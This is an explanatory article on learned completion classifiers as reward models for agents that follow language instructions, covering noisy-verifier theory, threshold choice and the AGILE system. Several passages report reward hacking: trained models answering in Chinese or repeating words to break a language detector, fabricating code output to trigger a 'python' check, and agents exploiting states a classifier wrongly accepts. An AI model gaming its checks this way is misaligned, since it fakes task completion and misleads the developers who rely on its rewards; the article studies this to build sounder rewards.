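# Learned completion classifiers as reward models for agents that follow language instructions

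## What is a completion classifier, and what problem does it solve?

A completion classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an observation and a written instruction and predicts whether the observation shows the instruction completed. Some researchers call it a success detector. Developers mainly use it to train agents, which are programs that act in an environment, such as a simulated house, a web browser or a robot's workspace, and learn from a numerical signal called the reward. Often no program can check whether an agent has followed a written instruction, so developers can use the classifier's prediction as the reward.

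Agents that follow language instructions are usually trained with reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Training adjusts the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, to increase the expected sum of rewards. This sum usually includes a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

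An agent that follows instructions receives a sentence as an additional input. In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) trained such an agent in a simulated world of 20 named blocks. The agent received a camera image and a sentence such as "Place the Toyota east of SRI", picked one of 81 actions at every step, and had to output a STOP action at the end. Tasks took about 15 steps on average. The agent earned a reward of 1 for stopping in the right state and a penalty of 1 for stopping in a wrong one. Every other step carried a small penalty, so shorter routes earned more reward.

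Software has to determine whether the agent stopped in the right state. That was simple here because the simulator held the position of every block and the training data included a correct end state for every instruction. Robotics researchers call such an environment instrumented. If either the instrumentation or the recorded end state is missing, there is no obvious way to decide when to give the reward of 1.

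### The true objective as a set of goal states

For an instruction i, let G(i) be the set of all states of the environment in which i counts as completed. The true objective is then a function of the state s and the instruction:

R(s, i) = 1 if s lies in G(i), and 0 otherwise.

Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2024) use this formulation in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning of Generalizable Language-Conditioned Policies*, for environments whose states can be described in text. Their agent's score is the discounted sum of these ones and zeros, so reaching the goal set sooner scores higher. They assume that the mapping from instructions to goal sets exists but that nobody has access to it, which is usually the case. For example, people can mostly agree on whether a key is in someone's hand, but no one has a list of all the states in which it is.

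Some instructions cannot be judged from the final state alone. "Open the door after you pick up the key" specifies an order of events, but the final state, with the door open and the key in hand, is the same whichever came first. Pouplin and colleagues consider only goals that can be expressed as a set of states and leave the rest to future work. Judging an instruction about order requires a record of the whole episode, or at least an observation that includes some history.

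Even a simple instruction can have an enormous number of goal states. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks" and shows four arrangements that satisfy it, each with the L in a different place and orientation and irrelevant blue blocks in different positions. In the paper's grid world, 36 instructions of this sort covered about 390 million correct arrangements.

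To check whether an agent has built an L shape from red blocks, a programmer would write a test rather than list every arrangement that counts. The programmer must decide how long the arms must be, whether a mirror image counts, and whether a stray red block may touch the corner. Each new instruction requires its own decisions. For "put a red circle above a blue square", Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether "above" covers a circle at the far top corner of the grid. They required the circle to be immediately adjacent to the square, and they admitted that this choice was arbitrary.

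A reward program that covers every instruction a user may give must interpret the whole instruction language, turning any valid sentence into a test on states. Writing such a program is tedious but possible for a small language. Ordinary English is ambiguous and often leaves details unstated, so the designer would have to solve language understanding by hand. A designer who could do that would have much less need for an agent that learns language from rewards.

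One way to avoid this problem is to design the instruction language so that a program can interpret it. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) does this for a grid world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. A short grammar generates every instruction, and a program called the verifier checks whether the agent's actions have fulfilled it. The grammar yields 2.48 × 10^19 instructions, but all of them combine four kinds of command, four kinds of object, six colours, some location phrases and a few connecting words. The grammar doesn't cover even a simple request such as "Fetch me the blue key".

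An interpreter also needs access to the state of the environment it is checking. A simulator can provide that state, but a kitchen cannot, and someone else's website usually cannot. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate computers, points out that hand-written verifiers cover only a handful of curated tasks and cannot check stored recordings, because no live environment remains to inspect.

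### Labelled pairs

The alternative is to collect examples. Suppose an agent in a simulated house receives this observation:

"You are in the kitchen. You carry a mug. You see an open fridge on your left. You see a plate on the table."

The wording resembles that of the text version of BabyAI, which, as *BALROG* (2024) describes, builds each observation from templates such as "You carry a" and "You see a" followed by an object. The observation shows that the instruction "pick up the mug" has been completed and that "close the fridge" has not. A validator, which may be a person, a program or a language model, makes these judgements. An observation and an instruction form a labelled pair, with the validator's verdict as the label. One observation can go into many pairs, since the validator can check it against any number of instructions.

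The instruction "wash the mug" is harder to judge because the text doesn't specify whether the mug is clean or dirty. The true objective depends on the state, but the classifier receives only an observation. If the observation omits the relevant fact, the classifier can at best estimate a probability, however much it is trained.

D(o, i) is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that instruction i has been completed, given observation o. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log D(o, i) for a pair labeled "completed" and −log(1 − D(o, i)) for a pair labeled "not completed". This loss is large when the classifier is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. A threshold, often 0.5, converts the probability into a yes-or-no decision.

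The approach relies on a completed instruction being easier to recognise than to define. A person can look at some blocks and say that they form an L without having defined an L. The classifier must also be correct about observations, and preferably instructions, that no validator has labelled, since a lookup table could handle the labelled pairs.

### Rewards from preferences, similarity and prompted judges

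Completion labels are not the only substitute for a programmed reward. The best-known alternative is the preference model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward function r so that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 equals

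exp(sum of r over clip 1) / [exp(sum of r over clip 1) + exp(sum of r over clip 2)].

The comparison depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change how clips of equal length compare, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to an average of zero. No particular score therefore means that a task is done. A preference model can rank two failed attempts to pick up a key, which may be useful, but a higher score does not mean that the attempt succeeded. Rankings suit matters of degree, such as the quality of a simulated robot's backflip. The reward function in that study also did not take an instruction as input. The people comparing clips read a description of the task, and each task needed its own model.

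Similarity scores need no task-specific labels. An encoder such as CLIP, trained to match images with captions, turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines the reward as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the goal and the current observation. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this reward was enough to train agents on most of the image-based tasks tried, though the featured tasks with a simulated humanoid worked only with the largest public CLIP model.

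*Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that comparing embeddings directly takes about 5 milliseconds a frame, against about 2 seconds when a model writes a caption first. On its small benchmark, which tests whether the score rises as a task moves through its stages, direct comparison reached 72% accuracy and the best captioning method 67%. However, an image can resemble what an instruction describes even when the task isn't complete. For example, a picture of a mug beside a sink matches "put the mug in the sink" fairly well.

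Similarity scores can be converted into the same form of output as a completion classifier's. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a method that compares the image with a set of possible goals, converts the similarities into probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 when the probability of the instructed goal passes a threshold. Unlike a completion classifier, the model was not trained on observations that a validator had marked as completed or not.

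The method most similar to a completion classifier is to prompt a large model afresh for every verdict. The model takes the same kind of input and returns the same kind of answer, but needs no training on the task. Sun and colleagues tested 27 such judges, all models that process images as well as text, on 1,019 recordings of agents using computers and phones, and scored them against human verdicts. On a subset of 284 hard cases, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The typical mistake was to accept a run in which the agent announced success but had failed.

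Agents trained on the verdicts of LLM judges do somewhat worse than agents trained on rule-based checks of the device. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares the two on 116 types of Android task. Agents trained with the rules reached 36.8% success, while those trained with judges that looked at screenshots reached 26.4% to 30.2%. The same rules also did the final scoring, so 36.8% is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison.

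The other difficulty is cost. Training can need millions of verdicts, and Sun and colleagues found that the few judges accurate enough to trust were too expensive at that scale. They therefore trained reward models of 9 and 35 billion parameters on about 100,000 judgements, which reduced the price of a verdict to between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of what it had been. Pouplin and colleagues had earlier trained much smaller networks on text states, using a language model's answers as the labels. Both methods produce completion classifiers, though those of Sun and colleagues are rather large. Prompted judges and classifiers can therefore be used together, with the judge validating the pairs from which the classifier learns.

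### From programmed rewards to learned ones

People wanted to give computers instructions in English long before learned completion classifiers existed. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved blocks in a simulated world on request, depended on hand-coded rules for the grammar and meaning of every word.

By 2009 researchers were using reinforcement learning to train programs to follow written instructions, and the reward was already a problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues trained a program to carry out Microsoft's troubleshooting guides in Windows 2000. Verifying that the program had fixed the computer's problem was "a challenging system issue in its own right", so they used a rough check instead. At least one word in the next sentence of the guide had to match the name of something on the screen. If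 none did, an earlier step had presumably gone wrong, and the reward was −1. They acknowledged that a word could also match by chance. The same difficulty did not arise for a puzzle game in the study, because the program could test directly whether the puzzle was solved.

Most later work used settings that resembled the puzzle game. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) placed an agent in rooms with objects. In its basic word-learning task, the agent received a reward of 1 for selecting the object the instruction described and −1 for selecting the wrong one. The simulator had placed the objects, so it already had the identity of each one.

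Misra and Artzi, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions with Reward Learning*, then tried to reward an agent in the blocks world without using the simulator's world state. They trained a network to estimate the distance between two states from images alone, and rewarded the agent for getting closer to an image of the goal. The blocks ended up 4.07 block-widths from their targets on average, modestly worse than the 3.60 with the instrumented reward, while random behaviour gave 15.3. The method still required an image of the goal for each instruction, so the network never had to connect a sentence with what would satisfy it.

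In 2018, Bahdanau and colleagues built AGILE, in which a network learns from examples to classify whether an image shows the goal of an instruction, and the agent learns from the network's outputs. At about the same time, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, learned rewards for language commands from demonstrations in visual environments. They argued that a learned reward carries over to new environments better than a learned policy does. Earlier attempts to learn rewards for instructions had relied on a formal language for specifying rewards, and Bahdanau and colleagues believed these two projects were the first to learn such rewards directly from pixels. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, said that applying instruction following more broadly requires evaluating completion automatically.

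### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A learned reward can be wrong in ways that a correct program cannot. In the kitchen example, a classifier that outputs "completed" for "close the fridge" commits a false positive. If it outputs "not completed" for "pick up the mug", that is a false negative. Counting both over a test set gives the two standard measures:

- Precision is the share of "completed" verdicts that are right: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
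- Recall is the share of real completions that the classifier finds: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).

A classifier can be highly accurate and still be useless. If only 5 in 100 observations show a completed instruction, a model that always outputs "not completed" is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows how much precision and recall can differ. The test used web-agent runs that experts had marked as successes or failures, and the models judged each run from text giving the goal, the agent's steps and a description of the final page. At a threshold of 0.5, a small decision model, Kev-4B, approved 88.0% of the successful runs (recall), but only 65.3% of the runs it approved were successes (precision). Large prompted judges had a higher precision of 77–89% on the same runs, but a recall of only 35–65%.

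Raising the threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall. The right setting depends on the use. When the classifier is used to train an agent, a false positive rewards the agent for a failed attempt, while a false negative leaves a successful attempt unrewarded.

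## How do its verdicts become a reward, and what do wrong verdicts cost?

To use a completion classifier as a reward, the training software gives it the current observation and the instruction, compares its output with a threshold, and gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0. The software may do this at every step or only at the end of the episode, and this choice heavily affects how much harm a wrong verdict does.

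### From observation to reward

The classifier first converts both inputs into lists of numbers. For the instruction, developers can reuse a language model that already exists. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, built a classifier for camera images of a robot arm. They used a small pretrained encoder, which they left unchanged, to turn each instruction into 768 numbers. With text observations, the same encoder can process the observation too, either separately or joined to the instruction as one passage. Further layers combine everything into a single number z, and the logistic function turns z into a probability:

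D(o, i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over N labelled pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log D(o, i) + (1 − y) log(1 − D(o, i))].

Here y is 1 for a pair labelled "completed" and 0 for any other. With natural logarithms, a completed pair adds 0.11 to the sum if the output is 0.9, and 4.6 if the output is 0.01. The derivative of a pair's loss with respect to z is D − y, so confident mistakes produce the largest gradients. If validators label a certain kind of pair "completed" 70% of the time, the loss on those pairs is lowest at an output of 0.7. The output can therefore serve as a probability, but only for the mix of pairs in the training data, and the agent may meet a very different mix.

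The reward is 1 if D(o, i) exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. If the reward were the probability itself, the agent would collect 30 from 100 steps in a state rated 0.3, far more than from a single completion. Binary rewards are also common in language model training, where developers use them to make the checker harder to exploit (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*).

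Many set-ups also end the episode when the classifier outputs "completed". In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a CLIP model served as the classifier by comparing images with goals, and an episode ended at the first reward of 1 or when time ran out. The agent therefore received one reward per completion, rather than one for every step it spent in a completed state.

### Which observations the classifier needs

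A classifier can tell that "pick up the mug" has been completed from a single observation containing "You carry a mug". But "move the stapler" describes a change, and a stapler lying on a desk looks the same whether or not anyone has moved it. Nair and colleagues therefore gave their classifier two images, one from the start of the episode and one from the current step, and trained it to judge whether the change between them fulfilled the instruction. "Move right" then means right of the starting position, so a robot that receives the instruction again keeps moving. In a text environment, the classifier can be given the starting and current descriptions, marked as before and after.

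If the reward depends on the starting state, the agent also needs to know that state. Otherwise two situations that look identical to the agent could earn different rewards for the same action. In Nair and colleagues' formulation, the policy receives both the initial and current states.

Two observations still cannot show whether an agent followed the instruction "close the drawer slowly". Like an instruction about order, it depends on the path between the observations, so Nair and colleagues exclude it. Text observations add another difficulty because they often describe only what is in view. If the instruction is "put the mug in the fridge", the text no longer mentions the mug once the agent has closed the fridge, and only an earlier observation shows where the mug went.

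A classifier that receives the whole history can in principle judge all of these, but it has to find the one relevant line in a much longer input. It will probably also need more labelled examples, because whole episodes vary more than single observations.

### One verdict per episode

The false-positive rate p is the chance that the classifier outputs "completed" when the instruction has not been completed. The false-negative rate q is the chance that it outputs "not completed" when the instruction has been completed, so recall is 1 − q. Assume p and q are the same in every state.

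If the agent fails (R = 0), it earns 1 with probability p. If it succeeds (R = 1), it earns 1 with probability 1 − q. A single formula, which Cai and colleagues state for language-model training, covers both cases:

expected reward = p + (1 − p − q)R.

Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction p of failures and rejects a fraction q of successes. These errors add a constant p to every policy's average reward and multiply the gap between success and failure by 1 − p − q. If p is 10% and q is 20%, a policy that succeeds in 60% of episodes earns 0.52 on average, and one that succeeds in 40% earns 0.38. The better policy earns more whenever p + q is below 1. All policies earn the same if p + q equals 1, and worse policies earn more if it is above 1.

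This result holds only if the verdict is the whole reward. Suppose that attempting a task incurs 0.3 in step penalties and succeeds 40% of the time. With correct verdicts, attempting it earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and stopping immediately earns nothing. With the noisy classifier above, attempting it earns 0.38 − 0.3 = 0.08, while stopping immediately earns 0.10 from false positives, so the agent would learn to do nothing.

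If developers know p and q, they can undo the distortion. Cai and colleagues describe two ways to do so:

- The backward correction replaces each reward r with (r − p) / (1 − p − q), whose average is the true reward. In the example, a "completed" verdict pays 1.29 and a "not completed" verdict pays −0.14. When p + q is close to 1, the division magnifies random variation and training can become unstable.
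- The forward correction needs only q. It weights the training update by q after a "completed" verdict and by q − 1 after a "not completed" verdict. The average weight is then zero for real successes and −(1 − p − q) for failures, so the agent learns by moving away from failures.

The theory of learning from such rewards comes mostly from work on language models that solve maths problems or write programs, where a checker gives one verdict on each finished answer. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same problem and scores each by how far its reward lies from the group's average. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate p and rejects correct ones at rate q, the expected reward is p for a wrong answer and 1 − q for a correct one. Subtracting the average removes the constant p and leaves a signal proportional to the difference, J = 1 −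 p − q, which is called Youden's index in statistics.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share b of wrong answers changes during this kind of training. In the simplest case,

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, b shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Random errors therefore affect the speed of learning but not where it ends: by their estimate, J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect checker. When they trained a small model on Python problems with injected errors, learning did turn into unlearning at about J = 0.

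In practice, training budgets are limited, and wrong verdicts then lower final performance as well as slow learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and compare results from Rad and colleagues. At J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. J was the same for both kinds of error, so it alone cannot explain the difference between 16.0 and 14.6.

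The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model being trained. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were wrong, close to the 76% it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were wrong, even though J was still 0.4. One Qwen maths model improved by 21 points with purely random rewards, from which it should have learned nothing, and researchers still disagree about why. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model and none trained agents that act over many steps, so it would be unwise to apply a tolerable error rate from this literature to an agent in a simulated house.

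Errors at the same rate can also do different amounts of damage depending on how they are distributed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems, in one condition with errors that each reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers to the same problem. At error rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of clean training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. A reversed group rewards wrong answers and penalizes right ones, but the correctly judged groups outnumber it and the comparisons within them remain intact. When 10% of individual answers received a wrong verdict instead, the best score was 0.864 (from only two runs), compared with 0.891 for group errors at the same rate and 0.900 without errors.

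### A verdict at every step

Agents that act over many steps often receive a verdict after each one, and the episode ends at the first "completed". An agent that never completes the instruction can therefore be wrongly judged successful at any step. If each of these verdicts is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a false success within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. To keep it below 5% over 100 steps, p must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%.

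This can reverse the ranking of behaviours even when p + q is tiny. Consider a classifier with p = 1% and q = 0, and two policies:

- The first policy heads for the goal and finishes at step 10, succeeding 55% of the time. Counting false successes along the way, it earns about 0.59.
- The second policy wanders around for 100 steps and never succeeds. It earns 0.63.

Discounting helps in this case because most of the wanderer's rewards come late. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first policy earns about 0.55 and the wanderer about 0.44. But a policy that succeeded less often than the first could still earn less than the wanderer.

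The problem arises because the number of verdicts varies between episodes. Suppose instead that every episode lasts exactly 100 steps and the agent receives a verdict as its reward at each step. The expected total is then 100p + (1 − p − q) × (the number of steps in a completed state), and random errors no longer change the ranking. But this rewards the agent for staying in a completed state, which suits "hold the door open" better than "ring the bell".

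Another solution is to let the agent declare that it has finished, as the blocks-world agent of Misra and colleagues did with its STOP action, and to judge only the state in which it stops. The classifier then goes back to giving one verdict per episode. A third solution is to require two "completed" verdicts in a row. If errors were independent, two false positives in a row would have probability p², and the chance of a false success within 100 steps would fall from 63% to about 1%.

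A trained classifier's errors are not independent. An ordinary network returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so an agent that stands still gets the same verdict repeatedly, and judging the same text a second time adds no information. The 63% is therefore only a rough indication of how large the problem can be, and the real figure depends on how many different observations the agent encounters and how similar they are.

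Precision can also be low when completions are rare, even if p and q are small. Suppose 1 observation in 500 shows a completion, recall is 95% and p is 1%. Of 50,000 observations, 100 show completions, and the classifier finds 95 of them. It also outputs "completed" for 499 of the other 49,900. Precision is 95 / (95 + 499), or about 16%, so roughly five in six rewards go to failures. Raising precision to 90% at the same recall would require p to be about 0.02%.

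If a program keeps generating attempts until the classifier approves one, the probability that the approved attempt is right equals the classifier's precision, no matter how many attempts the program can make. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the same limit for code that a model rewrites until it passes a set of tests. False positives in the tests limit how likely the passing code is to be correct, and extra computing power cannot raise that limit.

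### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold lowers p and raises q. The table compares two settings of an imaginary classifier.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate p | 1% | 0.05% |
| Recall (1 − q) | 95% | 70% |
| J = 1 − p − q | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a false success in 100 uncompleted steps | 63% | 5% |
| Precision if 1 observation in 500 is a completion | 16% | 74% |

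With one verdict per episode and random errors, the lenient setting is better because its J is higher. With a verdict at every step, the strict setting is probably better, because a false positive ends the episode, while a missed success may get another verdict at the next step. If errors were independent, the strict classifier would miss a lasting completion three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But if the observation does not change, the classifier will keep missing the completion.

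The usual threshold of 0.5 can be far too low. Nair and colleagues, for instance, trained on batches with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. After such training, an output of 0.5 means that the observation is equally typical of both. If only 1 in 500 observations is a completion when the agent is acting, an observation with that output has a 1 in 500 chance of being one. The output would have to reach 0.998 for the chance to be even. Developers should therefore choose the threshold using data with a realistic share of completions.

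Gupta and Joshi report that some researchers recommend maximising J and others precision, and do not resolve the disagreement. They cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice on precision, but Plesner and colleagues write that their experiments do not establish a general preference. In their most relevant experiment, two language models judged whether programs would pass tests. Both had recall above 90%, but the smaller judge had lower precision. The model trained on the smaller judge's verdicts peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.900 with real tests. Each judge was used in only one training run, and a judge's precision falls when the model being trained gets worse, so some of the difference in precision may be an effect of bad training rather than its cause.

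Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in maths. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 25.2% on six benchmarks before training, 41.1% after training with rewards from a rule-based checker, and 29.6% with rewards from a language-model judge. Gupta and Joshi found across the literature that rule-based answer checkers mostly make false negatives and language-model judges mostly make false positives. The results fit the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives, although the two checkers also differ in other ways.

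### Errors that depend on the state

The derivation above assumed that p is the same everywhere. In practice, a classifier's mistakes cluster in observations that share some feature, and the agent chooses which observations to bring about.

Suppose a classifier outputs "completed" for "pick up the mug" whenever the text mentions a mug next to a plate, and 1% of the uncompleted observations in the test set have that wording, so the measured p is 1%. If the errors were random, an agent judged once per episode would earn only 0.01 on average by failing. With this classifier, an agent that just walks to the table where the mug and plate are earns 1 every time, as much as one that picks up the mug. Failing in state s earns more reward on average than succeeding in state s′ whenever p(s) is greater than 1 − q(s′), which can happen even if the average p over a test set is low.

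State-dependent false negatives are usually less harmful than false positives. If the classifier misses some ways of completing an instruction, the agent can still earn rewards by completing it in other ways. If it misses all of them, the agent learns nothing about that instruction, but it isn't rewarded for failing.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on language models that added and subtracted decimals. They started with a perfect checker and added specific mistakes to it. With the perfect checker, training raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. In one experiment, the faulty checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost all correct answers initially received no reward. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. An OLMo model repeated English words in a way that made the language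 detector fail. Learning was slower but continued.

False positives had more varied effects. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer was passing after about 50 steps. Learning then stalled because almost every answer earned the same reward. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

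Egashira and colleagues explain the gap between the two words by measuring each trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are by the true standard. Models that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, but those that learned to use "python" wrote some code and then made up its output. How often the trigger appears before training also matters, since a rare trigger that goes with bad answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

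The checker's initial false-positive rate did not predict how well the trained models performed. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker's tolerance to accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

Even when J is positive, training can make a model worse if the checker's errors depend on the answer. Cai and colleagues gave a checker a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format, so J was at least 0.35 for every format. The checker always gave the same verdict on the same answer to the same problem. Training lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, but with the forward correction it raised the score to 31.9%. As Gupta and Joshi point out, no one has yet tested either correction on errors that a model can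 learn to trigger.

Some state-dependent errors are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs by Zhang on Python problems whose tests passed some wrong programs. These false passes inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change, and the amount of false reward did not grow over 800 steps. The model apparently never learned to produce the wrong programs that passed.

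An agent in a text world that builds its descriptions from templates has fewer ways to trigger the classifier's error than these language models do, because it cannot write "Certainly" into its own observation. It has to reach a state whose description triggers the error. On a website, or anywhere else the agent's typing appears in the observation, it can type the trigger itself.

### Accuracy and the speed of learning

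A more accurate classifier often trains a better agent. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, enlarging the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved precision and recall on stored recordings, and agents trained with the larger models performed better by the true reward. But a large gain in accuracy can bring only a small gain in performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

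One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how much the rewards vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that give graded scores, and defines accuracy as the share of output pairs ranked correctly. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly identical scores to the outputs the current policy is likely to produce, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward under the starting policy. It also proves, in a simplified setting, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong.

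The variance of a binary reward is m(1 − m), where m is the share of attempts that the classifier approves. If an agent succeeds once in 500 attempts, a perfect classifier gives a variance of about 0.002. A lenient classifier that also approves a tenth of the failures gives about 0.09. If those failures are near misses, such as reaching the mug without lifting it, the lenient classifier may help an untrained agent start learning much sooner. Later it hinders the agent, as it did the models that learned to give answers that were merely close. If the extra approvals are random, they add variance without adding information.

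The best reward model therefore depends on the policy it trains. Razin and colleagues also prove this for their setting. A classifier's error rates can change with the policy too. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier that judged answers without a reference solution. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

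## Can a learned classifier replace a programmed reward?

In a small simulated world, a learned classifier can replace a programmed reward almost completely. Bahdanau and colleagues appear to have run the first direct comparison, in which one agent learned from a completion classifier and others learned the same instructions from a programmed reward. The agent trained with the classifier succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, and the best agent trained with the programmed reward succeeded in 99.9%. But the classifier needed more than 100,000 examples of completed instructions, and its source of negative examples became less reliable as the agent improved.

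### How AGILE trains the classifier and the agent

The system, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), operates in a 5-by-5 grid containing blocks of three shapes and three colours. The agent can pick up, carry and drop the blocks. The classifier and the policy are separate networks, and each receives an instruction and a 56-by-56-pixel picture of the whole grid. The agent's marker changes colour when the agent is carrying a block, so the picture contains everything relevant to the task.

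In the main test, called the relations task, the instructions are formal expressions rather than English sentences. The expression for "put a red circle above a blue square", for example, combines the term NorthFrom with descriptions of the two blocks. The task uses five spatial relations and 15 ways to describe a block, by its shape, its colour or both. An instruction can also tell the agent to position itself relative to a block. These options combine to give 990 instructions.

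The standard classifier has a small module for each term and connects the modules according to the structure of the expression. For instance, the "circle" module's output feeds the "red" module, and the "north" module combines the results for the two blocks. The network therefore does not have to learn the grammar.

The positive examples are a fixed set of pairs, each with an instruction and a picture of a grid in which that instruction has been completed. Fu and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations, but AGILE needs only these end states, so the person or program supplying them doesn't have to know how to reach them.

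The software collects the negative examples automatically. While the agent attempts an instruction, it stores every state the agent passes through, together with the instruction, and treats these pairs as "not completed". The classifier and the policy train at the same time. Each classifier update uses 128 positive and 128 negative pairs, and the policy earns a reward at every step where the classifier's output exceeds 0.5. Episodes last 30 steps, so the agent earns the most by completing the instruction early and then leaving the blocks alone. An episode counts as a success if its final state fulfils the instruction.

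The method is adversarial because the policy earns rewards for reaching states that the classifier cannot distinguish from the positive examples, while the classifier learns to tell them apart. Bahdanau and colleagues adapted this arrangement from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to distinguish an agent's behaviour from an expert's.

Taking negatives from the agent's own attempts helps correct the classifier's errors in the states the agent reaches, which is where those errors matter. If the agent finds a wrong state that the classifier accepts, that state is stored as a negative, and later updates can lower its score.

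### When successes become negative examples

At the start of training, the agent rarely completes an instruction, so nearly all of the "not completed" labels are right. If it later learns to finish at step 10 and leaves the blocks in place for the remaining 20 steps, two-thirds of its states are completions wrongly labeled "not completed".

The effect on an ideal classifier follows from the loss. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the output that minimises the loss for a given pair is

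D(o, i) = f₊ / (f₊ + f₋),

where f₊ is the pair's frequency among the positives and f₋ is its frequency among the negatives. Let h be the share of the agent's states that are completions. If these completions have the same mix as the positive examples, then f₋ = h f₊ for every completed pair, and

D(o, i) = 1 / (1 + h).

For an untrained agent, h is close to 0 and D is close to 1. When h reaches two-thirds, D is 0.6, only slightly above the threshold. A trained agent may also favor some completed states over others, for example by always putting the red circle in the same corner. If a completed state is twice as common among the agent's completions as among the positive examples, D falls to 1 / (1 + 4/3), or about 0.43, and the classifier rejects a real success.

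To remedy this, Bahdanau and colleagues discard the states most likely to be completions. They score a sample of stored states with the current classifier and keep only the lowest-scoring fraction as negatives. They call this fraction the anticipated negative rate, ρ. At ρ = 25%, obtaining 128 negatives means drawing 512 states and discarding the 384 with the highest scores.

If ρ is too high, real successes remain among the negatives, but if it is too low, the classifier never trains on near misses, such as a red circle diagonally above the blue square, because they also score highly and are discarded. Near misses are the most informative negatives, and the rule discards many of them early in training, when there are few successes to remove.

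The rule also depends on the scores it is supposed to improve. If the agent finds a wrong state that the classifier scores above all others, then at ρ = 25% that state enters the negative examples only once it makes up more than three-quarters of the sample. The agent could exploit the error for a while before training corrected it.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed a different solution to the same problem in GAIL. They treat the agent's states as unlabelled, rather than as failures, and estimate what the loss on the failures would be. If a share η of the unlabelled states are successes, then

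(1 − η) × (average loss on failures) = (average loss on unlabelled states) − η × (average loss on successes).

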